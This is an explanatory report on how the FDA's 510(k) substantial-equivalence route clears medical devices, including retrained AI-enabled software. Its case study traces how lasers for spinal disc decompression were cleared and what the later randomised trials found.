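# Clearing frequently updated AI by substantial equivalence: the 510(k) route and the case of laser spine surgery

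## How US device clearance by substantial equivalence works

Most medical devices that need review before sale in the US reach patients through Section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under this section, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears a device if its maker shows that it is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale, called the predicate. People often confuse clearance with approval, which the FDA grants through a stricter route for high-risk devices.

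Lasers for treating spinal discs reached patients through 510(k) years before controlled trials compared patients treated with them to similar patients who had ordinary surgery. About 96 percent of the AI-enabled devices on the FDA's public list also came through 510(k). These are medical devices that include an AI software function. Their makers can retrain the AI on new data and release new versions far more often than a laser company redesigns a laser. People disagree about whether comparing such a device with an older product is a good enough way to judge it. Much of the disagreement is about what the law requires when the comparison is made.

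### The 1976 law and its three risk classes

The 510(k) route goes back to the Medical Device Amendments, which became law on 28 May 1976. O'Reilly (2019), in *Left to Our Own Devices, What Did We Get Wrong?*, gives an insider's account of the drafting. He and the other negotiators started in 1975 from a framework that regulators and congressional staff had outlined, and they resisted anything like the cost and complexity of the application process for new drugs. They intended substantial equivalence, the gatekeeping step, as a temporary way to compare newer devices with those already on the market, but it became permanent.

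The Amendments sort devices into three classes by how much control the government needs to have "reasonable assurance" that they are safe and effective. The U.S. Code's *Classification of devices intended for human use* (21 U.S.C. 360c) defines the classes and contains the equivalence test. Class I devices need only general controls, which apply to every device and include registration with the FDA, reporting of adverse events and manufacturing standards. Class II devices also need special controls, such as performance standards, patient registries or guidelines on what data to submit, and regulators know enough about each type of device to write them. A device is Class III if there is too little information to say that general or special controls would be enough, and if it also supports life, is substantially important in preventing ill health, or carries a potentially unreasonable risk.

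Class III partly reflects how little is known about a device, which helps explain why any device of a kind not on sale before 28 May 1976 starts there, however mundane it is. It leaves Class III if the FDA finds it substantially equivalent to another device (the predicate) whose type was on sale before that date or is a newer one that the FDA has already placed in Class I or II. The device then takes on the predicate's class and the requirements that go with it, so clearance classifies the device as well as permitting its sale.

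### Three ways onto the market

A Class III device normally needs premarket approval (PMA), which requires the maker to show directly that the device is safe and effective, without relying on a comparison with another product. Under the U.S. Code, the standard of evidence is "well-controlled investigations", including clinical studies where appropriate, but the FDA may accept other valid scientific evidence if qualified experts could fairly draw a conclusion from it. A PMA therefore doesn't guarantee that the device was tested in a randomised trial.

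Under the 510(k) route, the FDA compares a new device with an existing one, called the predicate. The maker notifies the FDA at least 90 days before it wants to start selling the device (this is called premarket notification) and waits for the agency's order. *The 510(k) Program* (2014), an FDA guidance document for makers and agency reviewers, explains that the agency relies in part on its earlier conclusion that the predicate is reasonably safe and effective, and examines the differences most closely. The more a new device differs from its predicate in ways that could matter to patients, the more evidence the maker has to provide. Most Class I devices are exempt from notification, so the 510(k) route is used largely for Class II devices.

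The De Novo route is for devices that carry little risk but have no predicate because nobody has sold anything like them. Since 2012, a maker has been able to request De Novo classification directly, without first filing a 510(k) and having it refused. The maker can recommend a class and, if it recommends Class II, must draft special controls. The FDA has a statutory deadline of 120 days to decide. *FDA AI-Enabled Medical Device Authorization Pathways* (2026), from the software vendor IntuitionLabs, describes the well-known case of IDx-DR, a program that the FDA authorised in April 2018 to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in adults without a physician reviewing the image. By law, a device that comes through De Novo can serve as a predicate, so the next company with a similar eye program can try the 510(k) route.

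### The equivalence test, question by question

Congress left "substantially equivalent" undefined in 1976, then wrote the FDA's existing practice into the statute in 1990. Under the current definition, a new device must have the same intended use as the predicate and either the same or different technological characteristics. If the characteristics are different, the maker must supply information showing that the device is as safe and effective as a legally marketed device, and the differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. Reviewers use a flowchart to apply these criteria.

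The review begins with the predicate, and the 510(k) fails if there is no valid one. The predicate can be a device that was on sale before the 1976 law and does not need a PMA, a device that the FDA has since moved down from Class III, a device with its own 510(k) clearance, or one from the De Novo route. The FDA cannot accept a device that it has taken off the market or that a court has found misbranded or adulterated. Makers can cite several predicates if each has the same intended use as the new device. They cannot "split" the predicate by taking the intended use from one product and the technology from another with a different use.

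The next test is intended use, which causes more trouble than one might expect. The FDA distinguishes a device's intended use, which is its general purpose, from its indications for use, which are the specific disease or condition and the patients named on the label. Intended use is broader, so two devices can have different indications and still pass this test. For example, a metal plate for fractures in the middle of a long bone and a plate for fractures at the ends have the same intended use, fixing broken long bones. Some devices have only a "tool type" indication that mentions no disease, and the standard example is a scalpel for cutting tissue.

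A new indication becomes a new intended use when it raises a safety or effectiveness issue that the predicate did not raise, or could make an existing one significantly worse. Deciding this takes judgement, as two of the FDA's own examples show. In one, the maker of a surgical tool cleared for destroying heart tissue wants to sell it for treating atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The tool does the same thing to the tissue, but curing the irregular rhythm takes a long, maze-like pattern of scars, which brings its own dangers and may not work. The FDA therefore finds a new intended use and requires a PMA. In the other example, a laser system has one handpiece for general work on soft tissue and another for removing tattoos. The FDA clears the system because tattoo removal falls within the general purpose of lasers, "incision, excision, ablation, vaporization of soft tissue". Congress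 saw the difficulty and in 1997 ordered the FDA to publish principles for deciding when a specific use falls outside a general one.

The FDA determines a device's intended use from the labelling that the maker proposes. If the agency's device chief thinks people are reasonably likely to use the device for something not on the label, and that this could cause harm, the chief can require a statement about that use in the labelling. The FDA must still clear the device with that statement if it otherwise meets the test. If the intended use is new, the 510(k) fails. This is uncommon. In 2014 the FDA said that new intended uses accounted for roughly a tenth of its findings of "not substantially equivalent".

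A device that has passed the earlier steps and has the same technology as its predicate is substantially equivalent. A device with different technology can still be cleared, but it needs further review. The law treats technology as different if there is a significant change in "materials, design, energy source, or other features", and the FDA counts software among the features. Reviewers then ask whether the change raises a different question of safety or effectiveness, meaning one that did not apply to the predicate and that poses a significant concern. For example, a laser tool for dissecting embryos raises the question of how heat affects the embryo, which did not apply to a predicate that cuts mechanically. The laser tool is therefore not substantially equivalent. Such outcomes are rare, according to the FDA, even though new devices commonly differ from their predicates in technology.

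Reviewers turn to performance data only after that. The Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) version of the chart, *510k Decision Making Flowchart*, has one box at this stage for whether the test methods are acceptable and another for whether the data demonstrate equivalence.

A maker's options after a refused 510(k) depend on the reason for the refusal. If the device has no predicate, has a new intended use, or uses technology that raises different questions, it stays in Class III by law, and more testing cannot get the 510(k) cleared. The maker must seek a PMA or, if the risk is low or moderate, file a De Novo request. If the only problem is insufficient evidence, the FDA first asks for what is missing, and the maker can file a new 510(k) with better data even after a refusal.

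### How much evidence the FDA may ask for

The law also limits what the FDA can ask for. When the agency requests information about a technological difference, it may ask only for what is necessary to decide equivalence, which the U.S. Code defines as the minimum that would support the decision. It must also consider the least burdensome means of showing equivalence. Under the same provision, these limits do not change the standard for equivalence. They date from 1997, and the FDA regards the idea behind them as good practice for 510(k) reviews in general.

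In practice, reviewers start with a description of the device, though very few submissions are cleared on that alone. They then consider bench tests, such as software validation or checks of mechanical strength, and laboratory analysis of samples from patients, followed by animal studies and tests of how materials react with the body, and finally clinical data. In 2014 the FDA's Office of Device Evaluation requested clinical data for fewer than 10 percent of the 510(k)s it reviewed. That figure is twelve years old and covers all kinds of devices, so it is a poor guide to what AI makers submit today.

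The FDA most often asks for clinical data because bench tests cannot reproduce what happens in use. It may also ask for them when the technology differs significantly without raising different questions of safety or effectiveness, or, in rare cases, to decide whether a new indication still falls within the old intended use. In one of the FDA's examples, a maker changes how software analyses a patient's anatomy or physiology, and the device may need testing on patients to make sure that it performs as well as the previous version. A pattern of injuries, or published studies with poor results, may also lead the agency to expect more evidence from every later device of that kind.

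"Clinical data" can be much weaker evidence than a controlled trial. The FDA's guidance contains a sample summary for a fictional stapling device that treats chronic acid reflux. The main study has 72 patients, six months of follow-up and no comparison group. Median symptom scores improve by 79.3 percent, against 79.2 percent in the published trial of the predicate, and the summary concludes that the two devices are similarly effective. The agency wrote the sample to show manufacturers how to lay out a summary, not to set a standard of proof, but it apparently saw nothing unusual in the evidence.

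### An invented example: software that flags wrist fractures

The core of a typical AI-enabled device is a model, a mathematical function with many adjustable values called parameters. Developers train it on examples, such as X-rays on which specialists have marked the fractures, and a computer adjusts the parameters until the model's output mostly matches the marks. They test the model on X-rays that weren't used in training, then usually "lock" it by fixing the parameters, so that the same image always produces the same output. Months later, the maker may have more images, perhaps from new hospitals or a new scanner, and may retrain the model, which changes the parameters and produces a new version. The label and the screen that the doctor sees may stay the same even though the output differs for some patients, and the new output may not be better for all of them.

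Suppose a company has a locked model that marks suspected wrist fractures on adults' X-rays for a radiologist to confirm. The company cites as its predicate an older program that has 510(k) clearance for the same job but uses rules hand-written by engineers. The predicate is valid and the intended use is the same, but the technology is different because a trained model has replaced the rules. Reviewers could reasonably decide that this doesn't raise a different question, because they already had to ask how many fractures the older program misses and how many healthy wrists it flags.

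The company runs both programs on the same 1,000 X-rays, in which specialists have already identified the fractures. The old program finds 90 percent of the fractures and the new one 92 percent, with no more false alarms. If the FDA accepts the methods and the data, it clears the new program. The company has shown that its program detects fractures at least as well as the predicate, without having to show that patients heal better when a radiologist uses either program. Under the minimum-information rule, the FDA could ask for evidence of better healing only if that evidence were necessary to decide equivalence.

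Small changes to the plan can lead to different outcomes. If the company wants to sell the program for screening children who have no symptoms, it has changed both the patients and the purpose, and the FDA singles out both kinds of change as likely to create a new intended use. If the program is to send people home without a radiologist checking, nobody would catch a missed fracture. The FDA might well decide that the predicate never raised that problem, in which case the company would need to use De Novo, the route IDx-DR took. If the new program had found only 80 percent of the fractures, the company could improve the model, test it again and submit another 510(k).

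The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a briefing for Congress, points out that the FDA's scheme evaluates a device at one point in time and assumes that it will stay largely the same, whereas AI-enabled devices are expected to change. Separate rules govern which changes, including retraining, need a new submission.

### Chains of predicates

Once the wrist program is cleared, it can serve as a predicate itself. A rival might cite it to seek clearance for a program that covers wrists and hands, and a third company might cite the rival's program for one that also covers elbows and uses a different kind of model. Each maker compares its product with the one before, and nobody has to compare the elbow program with the hand-written rules at the start of the chain. The drift that can build up this way, even when every step is small, is called predicate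 creep.

Makers are free to choose an older predicate, and any legally marketed Class I or II device will do, but the FDA notes that they often pick one with a recent clearance. How much a chain can support depends partly on where it begins. A chain that starts with a De Novo device goes back to a product that the FDA once assessed on its own merits. One that starts with a device from before May 1976 goes back to a product that reached the market before the Amendments existed, though expert panels did later help the FDA to classify devices of its type. The bar on bad predicates is also fairly narrow. It covers removal by the FDA and certain court findings, so on the wording of the statute a device that its maker quietly withdrew could still serve. (The FDA's sample summary does state whether the predicate has had a design-related recall.)

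### How AI-enabled devices have come to market

The FDA publishes its official list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised for sale on a web page, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. It warns that the list is "not a comprehensive resource". The agency selects entries by searching for AI-related terms in the public summaries of its decisions, so the list can miss a device whose summary never mentions AI.

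The FDA does not publish a breakdown by route, but each entry has a submission number that begins with K for a 510(k), DEN for a De Novo request or P for a PMA. IntuitionLabs downloaded the list on 5 September 2026 and sorted it by these prefixes:

| Route | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | 1,553 | 96.2% |
| De Novo | 40 | 2.5% |
| PMA | 21 | 1.3% |
| Total | 1,614 | 100% |

The total is consistent with other counts. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counted about 1,600 in the same month, and the Congressional Research Service put the FDA's own figure at about 1,450 in June. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) places about three-quarters of the entries in radiology.

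Each entry is an authorisation, and one product can have several. IntuitionLabs cites a taxonomy in *npj Digital Medicine* in which 1,016 authorisations between 1995 and 2024 covered 736 distinct devices. Much of the difference presumably comes from makers seeking authorisation for modified versions of products they already sold.

The 96 percent share for AI-enabled devices is close to the share for medical devices in general. Shapiro, in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, put the 510(k) share of all devices requiring premarket review at about 98 percent, with the remaining 2 percent going through PMA or a variant of it for humanitarian use. The comparison is rough because his figure is older and does not count De Novo separately. Still, AI does not seem to have received special treatment. Regulators have mostly put AI-enabled devices in Class II, and Class II devices generally go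 through 510(k).

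## How lasers were cleared for use on spinal discs

Some public files on disc lasers hold little more than a name and a date. Others show which older products the makers used for comparison and, from the late 1990s, what kind of evidence they sent to the FDA.

### Lowering the pressure in a disc

A spinal disc has a soft, watery centre inside a tough ring. When the centre bulges out of place (a herniated disc), it can press on a nerve root and cause sciatica, a pain that runs down the leg. In ordinary surgery, a surgeon cuts through to the disc and removes the part that presses on the nerve. In percutaneous laser disc decompression (PLDD), a doctor numbs the skin and guides a hollow needle into the centre of the disc using X-ray images. The doctor then passes a thin laser fibre through the needle and vaporises some of the tissue.

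Choy (2005), in *Percutaneous laser disc decompression*, argues that vaporising a little of a disc's centre should lower the pressure inside it and let the bulge draw back from the nerve. The centre is 60 to 80 percent water, which barely compresses, so in a closed disc a small change in volume causes a large change in pressure. Choy reports that a change of 1 millilitre alters the pressure by 312 kilopascals, about three times atmospheric pressure. Schenk, Brouwer and colleagues (2006), in the literature review *Percutaneous Laser Disk Decompression*, add that the heat changes proteins in the disc so that it takes up less water, which should keep the pressure down.

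This depends on the disc being closed. If the ring has torn and a piece of the centre has escaped, lowering the pressure inside may not pull the piece back. Schenk and colleagues therefore consider only "contained" herniations suitable. Choy would also treat escaped material that is still connected to the disc, but agrees that free fragments are a reason not to use the laser.

After two years of laboratory experiments at Columbia University in New York, Choy and the surgeon Peter Ascher treated the first patient in Graz, Austria, in mid-February 1986. By 2002, doctors had performed about 35,000 of these procedures worldwide.

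### The "approval" of 1991

The FDA decides whether a company may sell a device for stated uses. It does not approve procedures, although reviews often say, as Schenk and colleagues do, that it approved PLDD in 1991. The disc laser records from around that date are also 510(k) clearances, not approvals. The FDA's later clearance letters to Trimedyne, a Californian laser company, mention a rule on "misbranding by reference to premarket notification", which bars companies from presenting clearance as official approval.

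Nor was 1991 the beginning. Innolitics' *KTP/532 Surgical Laser for Percutaneous Diskectomy*, one of many FDA records that this company republishes online, shows that the FDA cleared a laser from the firm Laserscope for disc surgery through the skin on 2 February 1990. Three clearances from 1991 could lie behind the usual date:

- On 5 September, the FDA cleared Trimedyne's OmniPulse laser. The entry in the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database names no disc use.
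- On 1 November, it cleared "laser endoscope disc decompression kits" from Medical Laser, Inc. The record *510(k) K913136* lists them as general surgery trays.
- On 30 December, it cleared a laser product from a company called Percudisc. The record *Percudisc(TM) System* also lists a "PLDD delivery system/procedure kit" from the same firm, cleared in August 1992.

Schenk and colleagues do not name a device, so it is unclear which of these, if any, they meant. None of the records describes the evidence the company submitted.

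### A rule written for other lasers

The FDA placed these lasers under a regulation, 21 CFR 878.4810, whose title covers laser instruments for "general and plastic surgery and in dermatology". The text describes a carbon dioxide laser for cutting, destroying or removing tissue in general surgery and dermatology, and an argon laser for destroying or coagulating tissue in dermatology. The regulation puts both in Class II and does not mention the spine.

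It does not mention the lasers that doctors mostly used on discs either. These were holmium:YAG, Nd:YAG and KTP lasers, named after the crystals in them. Each emits light at a different wavelength, which affects how strongly water absorbs the light, and so how far the heat spreads. The wavelength also affects how the beam can reach the disc. Schenk and colleagues point out that a carbon dioxide beam cannot travel through a glass fibre. One group that tried this laser on discs had to send the beam through a metal tube, which heated up and damaged nerve roots in 4 of 50 patients.

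Disc lasers could still enter the category because a cleared device takes its predicate's class. The range of products under a regulation can therefore grow while its wording stays the same. A 1995 FDA list of classified surgical lasers had separate entries for lasers used on the ear, nose and throat, in gynaecology and on the eye, but none for the spine.

### Five files from Trimedyne

Trimedyne has the most complete public record. The FDA's website has its *510(k) Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Information* (2002), and Innolitics has copies of the company's other files, starting with *OmniPulse/OmniPulse-MAX* (1997). All five files cover holmium lasers.

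| Cleared | File | Disc use | Predicates for the laser | Evidence according to the summary | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1997 | K962632 | "Discectomy" | Two carbon dioxide lasers; Trimedyne's Optilase Nd:YAG laser | No clinical tests; laboratory tests of the fibres | Innolitics |
| October 1999 | K992574 | Lumbar (lower back), through the skin | Coherent's VersaPulse Select laser; the Optilase; a device for breaking up stones | None described | Innolitics |
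| September 2002 | K013974 | Lumbar, cervical (neck) and thoracic (chest level) | "Standard surgical instruments, such as knives and forceps" | Animal data and published human data | Trimedyne |
| September 2004 | K041660 | As in 2002 | Trimedyne's own holmium laser | No clinical or non-clinical data | Innolitics |
| November 2004 | K043012 | As in 2002 | Two earlier Trimedyne holmium lasers | No clinical or non-clinical data | Innolitics |

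The September 2004 file led to clearance of a Trimedyne laser for use on discs in the neck, and it contained no tests of any kind. But the FDA had received animal and human data for the same disc uses two years earlier, and Trimedyne was only modifying and clarifying the label of a laser that it already sold. The November file was for a smaller model, the OmniPulse Mini, which the FDA cleared 15 days after receiving the submission. Trimedyne argued that all of the new laser's characteristics fell within ranges that the FDA had already cleared.

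So the quality of the 2002 evidence matters most, but the public summary does not identify any studies. The human data came from published literature, which was thin at the time. Schenk and colleagues later reviewed 16 clinical studies of lumbar PLDD and found no randomised trials. Fifteen of the 16 had appeared by 2002, and 14 of those were case series, in which doctors report their own patients' outcomes without a comparison group.

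The FDA seems to have taken some care over the 2002 file. Its number begins with 01, meaning it was submitted in 2001, so the review took more than eight months. The label also restricts the neck and chest-level uses to patients with uncomplicated herniations, scans that match their symptoms, and no improvement after 12 weeks of treatments such as physical therapy and medication. Trimedyne's files show no such restrictions for the lumbar use.

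### Following the predicates back

The 2002 predicate is the strangest entry in the table. A surgeon can remove disc tissue with a knife and forceps, so the general purpose is arguably the same, and the FDA allowed laser companies to cite devices other than lasers. But a knife does not heat tissue, and heat is why the embryo laser in the FDA's later example failed the test. A laser that boils tissue close to spinal nerves seems to raise a similar question. The reviewers' reasoning is not public, but they may have thought they had already dealt with heat, since the FDA had cleared lasers for many kinds of surgery, including Trimedyne's own laser for lumbar discs.

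The lumbar use rests on a more ordinary chain of predicates. Trimedyne's 1999 file cites the VersaPulse Select, made by its competitor Coherent. Innolitics' *Modified VersaPulse Select Single Wavelength, Ho*, a Coherent file from April 1999, covers vaporising the two lowest lumbar discs through the skin and cites nine earlier files for Coherent's holmium lasers. The oldest is Innolitics' *Coherent Holmium:YAG Surgical Laser*, cleared on 30 November 1989. The public copy of that record lists neither the laser's uses nor its predicate, so the chain can't be traced further from it.

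The other branch ends just as early. Trimedyne cited its Optilase laser in both 1997 and 1999. The record *Optilase YAG Model 1000* shows that the FDA cleared an early version on 3 January 1990, and does not name a predicate either. Both branches presumably start from a valid predicate, but the public files do not identify it. They also do not show when discs first appeared on a Coherent or Trimedyne label, or what evidence the FDA saw at the time.

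Many of the gaps exist because Congress did not require a public account of each submission until 1990. Even then, companies could either write a summary of the safety and effectiveness information or include a statement promising to give that information to anyone who asked. Trimedyne chose a statement for the *Laser-Assisted Disk Decompression Accessory Pack* that the FDA cleared in March 1993, so there is no summary.

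Another Coherent file shows how an intended use could carry over from one clearance to the next. Innolitics' *Modified VersaPulse Select Ho:YAG and Ho:YAG/Nd:YAG Lasers*, from May 1998, reports that Coherent supplied clinical data for a new use, removing prostate tissue. Disc surgery was already a listed use, and the summary mentions no new data for it.

### Examples that became indications

By then the FDA had noticed a problem with laser labels. In 1990 it had advised companies to describe a laser's uses broadly, by medical specialty and by what the beam does to tissue. Manufacturers asked to name specific operations as well, so the agency let them add a section of examples called "Applications". The FDA's *Guidance on the Content and Organization of a Premarket Notification* (June 1995) reported that companies had "often" promoted these examples as clinical indications and that the lists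 had grown "with little or no FDA involvement". The agency found it increasingly hard to ensure that adequate performance data supported each procedure.

The FDA's remedy was to abolish the "Applications" section and treat any example in a submission as an indication that needed clearance. The document is headed "DRAFT", although the FDA's website now lists it as final.

Under the FDA guidance, a company needed clinical data only if a reviewer decided that tests on the bench and on animal tissue could not adequately predict whether the new laser or new use would be as safe and effective as the predicate. The data then had to show that the surgeon could reach the site and that the laser worked in a controlled way. They also had to meet the fairly demanding requirement that the surgical effect and the patient's outcome be at least as good as with the predicate.

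The same guidance defined a laser's intended use as its main effect on tissue, such as cutting, coagulating or vaporising. Under that definition, a laser that vaporises a wart and one that vaporises part of a disc can have the same intended use, and the disc is only a new indication. The FDA seems to have seen it that way. Its sample label, for a fictional holmium laser called the "Acme Laser", used percutaneous laser disc decompression (PLDD) as the example of a specific indication. The guidance said that lasers for the heart and blood vessels needed a PMA, but it did not give PLDD as an example of a use that needed one.

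### When a specific use becomes a new one

Three years later, the agency explained how it decides whether a specific use still falls within a general one, as Congress had ordered in 1997. The FDA's *General/Specific Intended Use* (1998) offers no firm rule. It gives seven criteria, which the agency said its reviewers were already using:

1. Risk: does the specific use bring risks that the general use normally does not?
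2. Public health impact: does it affect public health to a significantly greater degree, for example because it reaches different patients?
3. Knowledge base: is there evidence that doctors already regard it as part of the general use?
4. Endpoints: can the measures of success for the general use also serve for the specific one?
5. Tool or treatment: does the physician use the device to perform a task, like a scalpel, or is the device itself the treatment, like a machine that breaks up kidney stones with shock waves?
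6. Adjunctive therapy: does the specific use depend on another product that the general use does not routinely need?
7. Design changes: has the maker altered the device for the specific use in a way that makes it less suitable for the others?

The FDA's main example of a refusal is liposuction. It had cleared powered suction devices for removing tissue and fluid during operations, and companies then wanted to sell new versions for removing fat to reshape the body. The agency required a PMA. Suction had previously been an aid to the surgeon, but now removing fat by suction was the purpose of the operation, and no controlled trial had validated that outcome. Many of the patients would be healthy. Removing large amounts of fat could also affect the metabolism or leave the skin permanently baggy, which were not concerns with the older devices.

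### Applying the criteria to discs

The FDA does not discuss disc decompression in its 1998 guidance. It had cleared the first lumbar uses years before, and it cleared the neck and chest-level uses afterwards. In each case the question is whether treating a disc goes beyond the general use of cutting and vaporising soft tissue.

The risks suggest that it does. The heat can damage the bone on either side of the disc or inflame the disc itself, and the needle can introduce an infection. In the neck and chest, the spinal cord runs right behind the discs. The counterargument is that any surgical laser can burn nearby tissue, and that complications were rare in most of the studies that Schenk and colleagues reviewed. But the FDA did not accept a similar argument for lasers that correct short sight. The agency refused to treat that use as ordinary tissue removal because it could damage a patient's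 vision, a risk that general use of the laser did not carry.

Public health impact also counts against clearance. Schenk and colleagues put the incidence of sciatica at 5 per 1,000 people a year, and in 20 to 40 percent of first episodes the pain is still disabling after six weeks. With a US population of about 250 million in 1990, that is roughly 250,000 to 500,000 people a year, though only some would have a contained herniation. When the FDA refused to clear a freezing device for destroying the lining of the womb, it counted the "hundreds of thousands" of women with abnormal bleeding as a large group. A company could reply that many people with sciatica would have had surgery anyway, but the same was true of many of those women.

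By the end of 1991, only one of the 16 studies in the review had appeared, so the knowledge base gave little reason to call laser decompression an accepted part of laser surgery. By 2002 there were far more reports on lumbar discs, but sceptics still dismissed the treatment as experimental. Surgeons had little experience with discs at chest level. In 2005 Choy, who had performed more than 2,500 lumbar procedures, reported only "more than 12" thoracic ones.

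The difference in endpoints is a strong argument that PLDD is a new use. A laser used for general surgery succeeds if it removes the intended tissue, which a test on animal tissue can show. PLDD succeeds if the patient's leg stops hurting, and a doctor can vaporise exactly the planned amount of disc and still leave the patient in pain. The FDA relied on this distinction in the case of the freezing device, where the relevant endpoint was reduced bleeding, not the amount of tissue destroyed.

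The two sides have most to say on the criterion of whether the laser is a tool or a treatment. Trimedyne compares it to knives and forceps, which are tools. That is fair in open surgery, where the surgeon can see the disc and choose what to remove. In PLDD, the laser takes over most of the operation. The doctor relies on a fall in pressure to draw back the tissue pressing on the nerve, rather than selecting that tissue for removal. In the studies that used only X-ray guidance, doctors delivered a preset amount of energy without watching its effect inside the disc. This use of the laser is closer to the stone-breaking machine than to the scalpel, and it resembles liposuction, where the device's action had become the purpose of the operation.

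Adjunctive therapy is a weaker argument for a new use. The doctor needs X-ray images to place the needle, unlike a surgeon who vaporises tissue in plain view. But X-ray guidance is common in many kinds of surgery, and fibres are standard equipment for these lasers.

The last criterion, design changes, clearly favours the companies. Trimedyne sold the same lasers for tattoos, gall bladders, kidney stones and discs, and adding the disc use did not make them worse at anything else.

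Although the FDA warned against treating the criteria as a scoring system, disc decompression looks more like the uses it refused than those it accepted, such as wrinkle removal with a laser already cleared for resurfacing skin. The best defense of the clearances is the wording of the labels. According to the FDA, naming a body part or tissue ordinarily stays within the general use, while naming a disease ordinarily does not. Trimedyne's 1999 label mentions only "Percutaneous Lumbar Discectomy, soft and cartilagineous tissue", which reads like a body part and a technique. The 2002 label is harder to defend because it mentions patients with herniated discs and pain down the arm.

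The FDA also said that it cleared the "vast majority" of submissions of this kind, some only after seeing clinical data. It may have regarded the 2002 file as one of those, and accepted the animal data and published studies as enough support for the new use. If it had decided that the intended use was new, Trimedyne would have needed a PMA, though that would not have guaranteed a randomised trial.

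## What later trials of laser disc surgery found, and how far the clearance route was responsible

The first randomised trial to compare laser disc decompression with ordinary surgery came out in 2015, 25 years after the FDA cleared a laser for disc surgery through the skin. The laser did about as well as surgery on the main measure, but many more of the laser patients later needed another operation.

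### The evidence before the trial

In the larger studies that Schenk and colleagues reviewed, between 75 and 87 percent of patients had a successful outcome, but the studies defined success differently. Sciatica often fades without any procedure, and almost none of the studies had a comparison group, so nobody could tell how many of these patients would have improved anyway.

One of the studies suggests that results depend heavily on choosing the right patients. Only 41 of its 164 patients clearly met the criteria for PLDD, such as leg pain and a herniation that tests had shown to be contained, and 71 percent of them did well. The doctors had also used the laser on 42 patients who clearly failed the criteria, and only 29 percent of them did well. The other 81 patients had incomplete tests or records.

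In 2010 NICE, the body that advises Britain's National Health Service on treatments, assessed the procedure using similar evidence. Its *Interventional procedure overview of percutaneous intradiscal laser ablation in the lumbar spine* covers 2,530 patients but includes no peer-reviewed randomised trial. The largest comparison came from Italy, where Tassi reported good or excellent results in 84 percent of 500 laser patients and 86 percent of 500 patients who had microdiscectomy, which is ordinary disc surgery through a small incision. However, the microdiscectomy patients had their operations between 1997 and 2001 and the laser patients between 2002 and 2004, so other things may have changed in between.

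NICE found a conference abstract about a British randomised trial of 29 patients, which compared laser treatment with a steroid injection near the spinal nerves. The researchers stopped the trial early because the two groups were doing equally well. With so few patients, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit.

Experts disagreed about PLDD. One of NICE's two specialist advisers, who performed it regularly, called it established, while the other, who had never performed it, considered its safety and efficacy uncertain. Goupille and colleagues concluded in 2007 that PLDD could not be considered validated, but a society of American pain physicians strongly recommended it in 2009.

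NICE's *Percutaneous intradiscal laser ablation in the lumbar spine* (2010) supports the procedure, describing the evidence as "adequate" for use under normal arrangements. It limits the procedure to patients with severe pain that other treatments have not relieved, a bulging but intact disc, and no nerve damage that requires surgery. NICE renumbered the guidance in January 2026 but did not change the recommendations, so they are still based on evidence from before the 2015 trial.

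### The randomised trial

Brouwer, Peul and colleagues (2009), in *Effectiveness of percutaneous laser disc decompression versus conventional open discectomy*, described the plan for a trial in eight Dutch hospitals. Eligible patients were adults up to 70 who had had sciatica for at least six to eight weeks, were candidates for surgery, and had a herniation filling no more than a third of the spinal canal. The laser patients had a needle placed under local anaesthetic, guided by a CT scanner, and could go home after about 15 minutes of observation. The surgery patients had an incision of 2 to 3 centimetres and stayed in hospital for two to seven days. Patients could not be kept from knowing which treatment they had received.

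The main measure was the Roland-Morris Disability Questionnaire, which scores how far sciatica limits daily life on a scale from 0 to 23, with higher scores being worse. The researchers wanted to show only that the laser was not worse by more than a fixed amount, called the non-inferiority margin. They set the margin at 4 points, which other researchers had recognised as the smallest difference that matters to patients.

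*Percutaneous laser disc decompression versus conventional microdiscectomy in sciatica* (Brouwer, Brand and colleagues, 2015) reported results for 115 patients, 57 assigned to the laser and 58 to surgery. After eight weeks, the two groups' average scores differed by 0.1 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval that extended no more than 2.3 points from zero. After a year they differed by 1.1 points, and the interval extended no more than 3.4 points from zero. Both intervals stayed within the 4-point margin, so PLDD was non-inferior on the trial's main measure.

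Patients recovered faster after surgery than after laser treatment. The hazard ratio for recovery was 0.64, which means that among patients still unwell at any given time, the recovery rate was about 36 percent lower with laser treatment than with surgery. The confidence interval ran from 0.42 to 0.97, so the true difference could be large or quite small.

The biggest difference was in how many patients needed another operation: 38 percent of the laser group within a year, against 16 percent of the surgery group. In the follow-up, Brouwer, Brand and colleagues (2017), in *Percutaneous laser disc decompression versus conventional microdiscectomy for patients with sciatica*, reported that the figures had risen to 52 and 21 percent after two years, although the main measures still showed no significant difference. Earlier studies had given doctors no reason to expect reoperation rates this high:

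| Study | Design | Follow-up | Further surgery after laser | Further surgery after conventional surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studies reviewed by Schenk and colleagues | Almost all without a comparison group | Varied | 4–25% | Not applicable |
| Tassi | Not randomised | 2 years on average | 3% | 7% |
| Brouwer and colleagues | Randomised | 1 year | 38% | 16% |
| Brouwer and colleagues | Randomised | 2 years | 52% | 21% |

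Part of the gap may come from who took part. Everyone in the Dutch trial was already a candidate for surgery and had access to a surgeon, which makes a second operation more likely. The researchers also described the surgery group's rate of second operations as high. But doctors in earlier studies may have lost track of some failures. In Choy's series of 518 patients, for example, 17 percent were out of contact after a year.

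The reoperations also affect what "non-inferior" means here. The researchers counted patients in the group to which they had been assigned, whatever happened next. Suppose a laser patient is still in pain after four months, has surgery and recovers. At one year that patient's good score goes to the laser group. So the trial compared a plan of "laser first, and surgery if that fails" with a plan of surgery straight away, and Brouwer and colleagues word their conclusion accordingly. Their protocol had warned that this kind of analysis tends to shrink differences and can make a worse treatment look equivalent, so they also planned to analyse patients by the treatment they had actually received. (The eight-week result probably suffers less from this problem, since fewer people would have had a second operation by then.)

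There is still a good case for trying the laser first. After two years, 48 percent of the laser group had avoided surgery. Van den Akker-van Marle, Brouwer and colleagues (2017), in *Percutaneous laser disc decompression versus microdiscectomy for sciatica*, found that the laser-first plan also cost the health system less in the first year, though it made little difference to costs for society as a whole. Many patients might reasonably choose the laser despite a roughly even chance of needing an operation later, but they would need to know those odds, which nobody could have told them before 2015.

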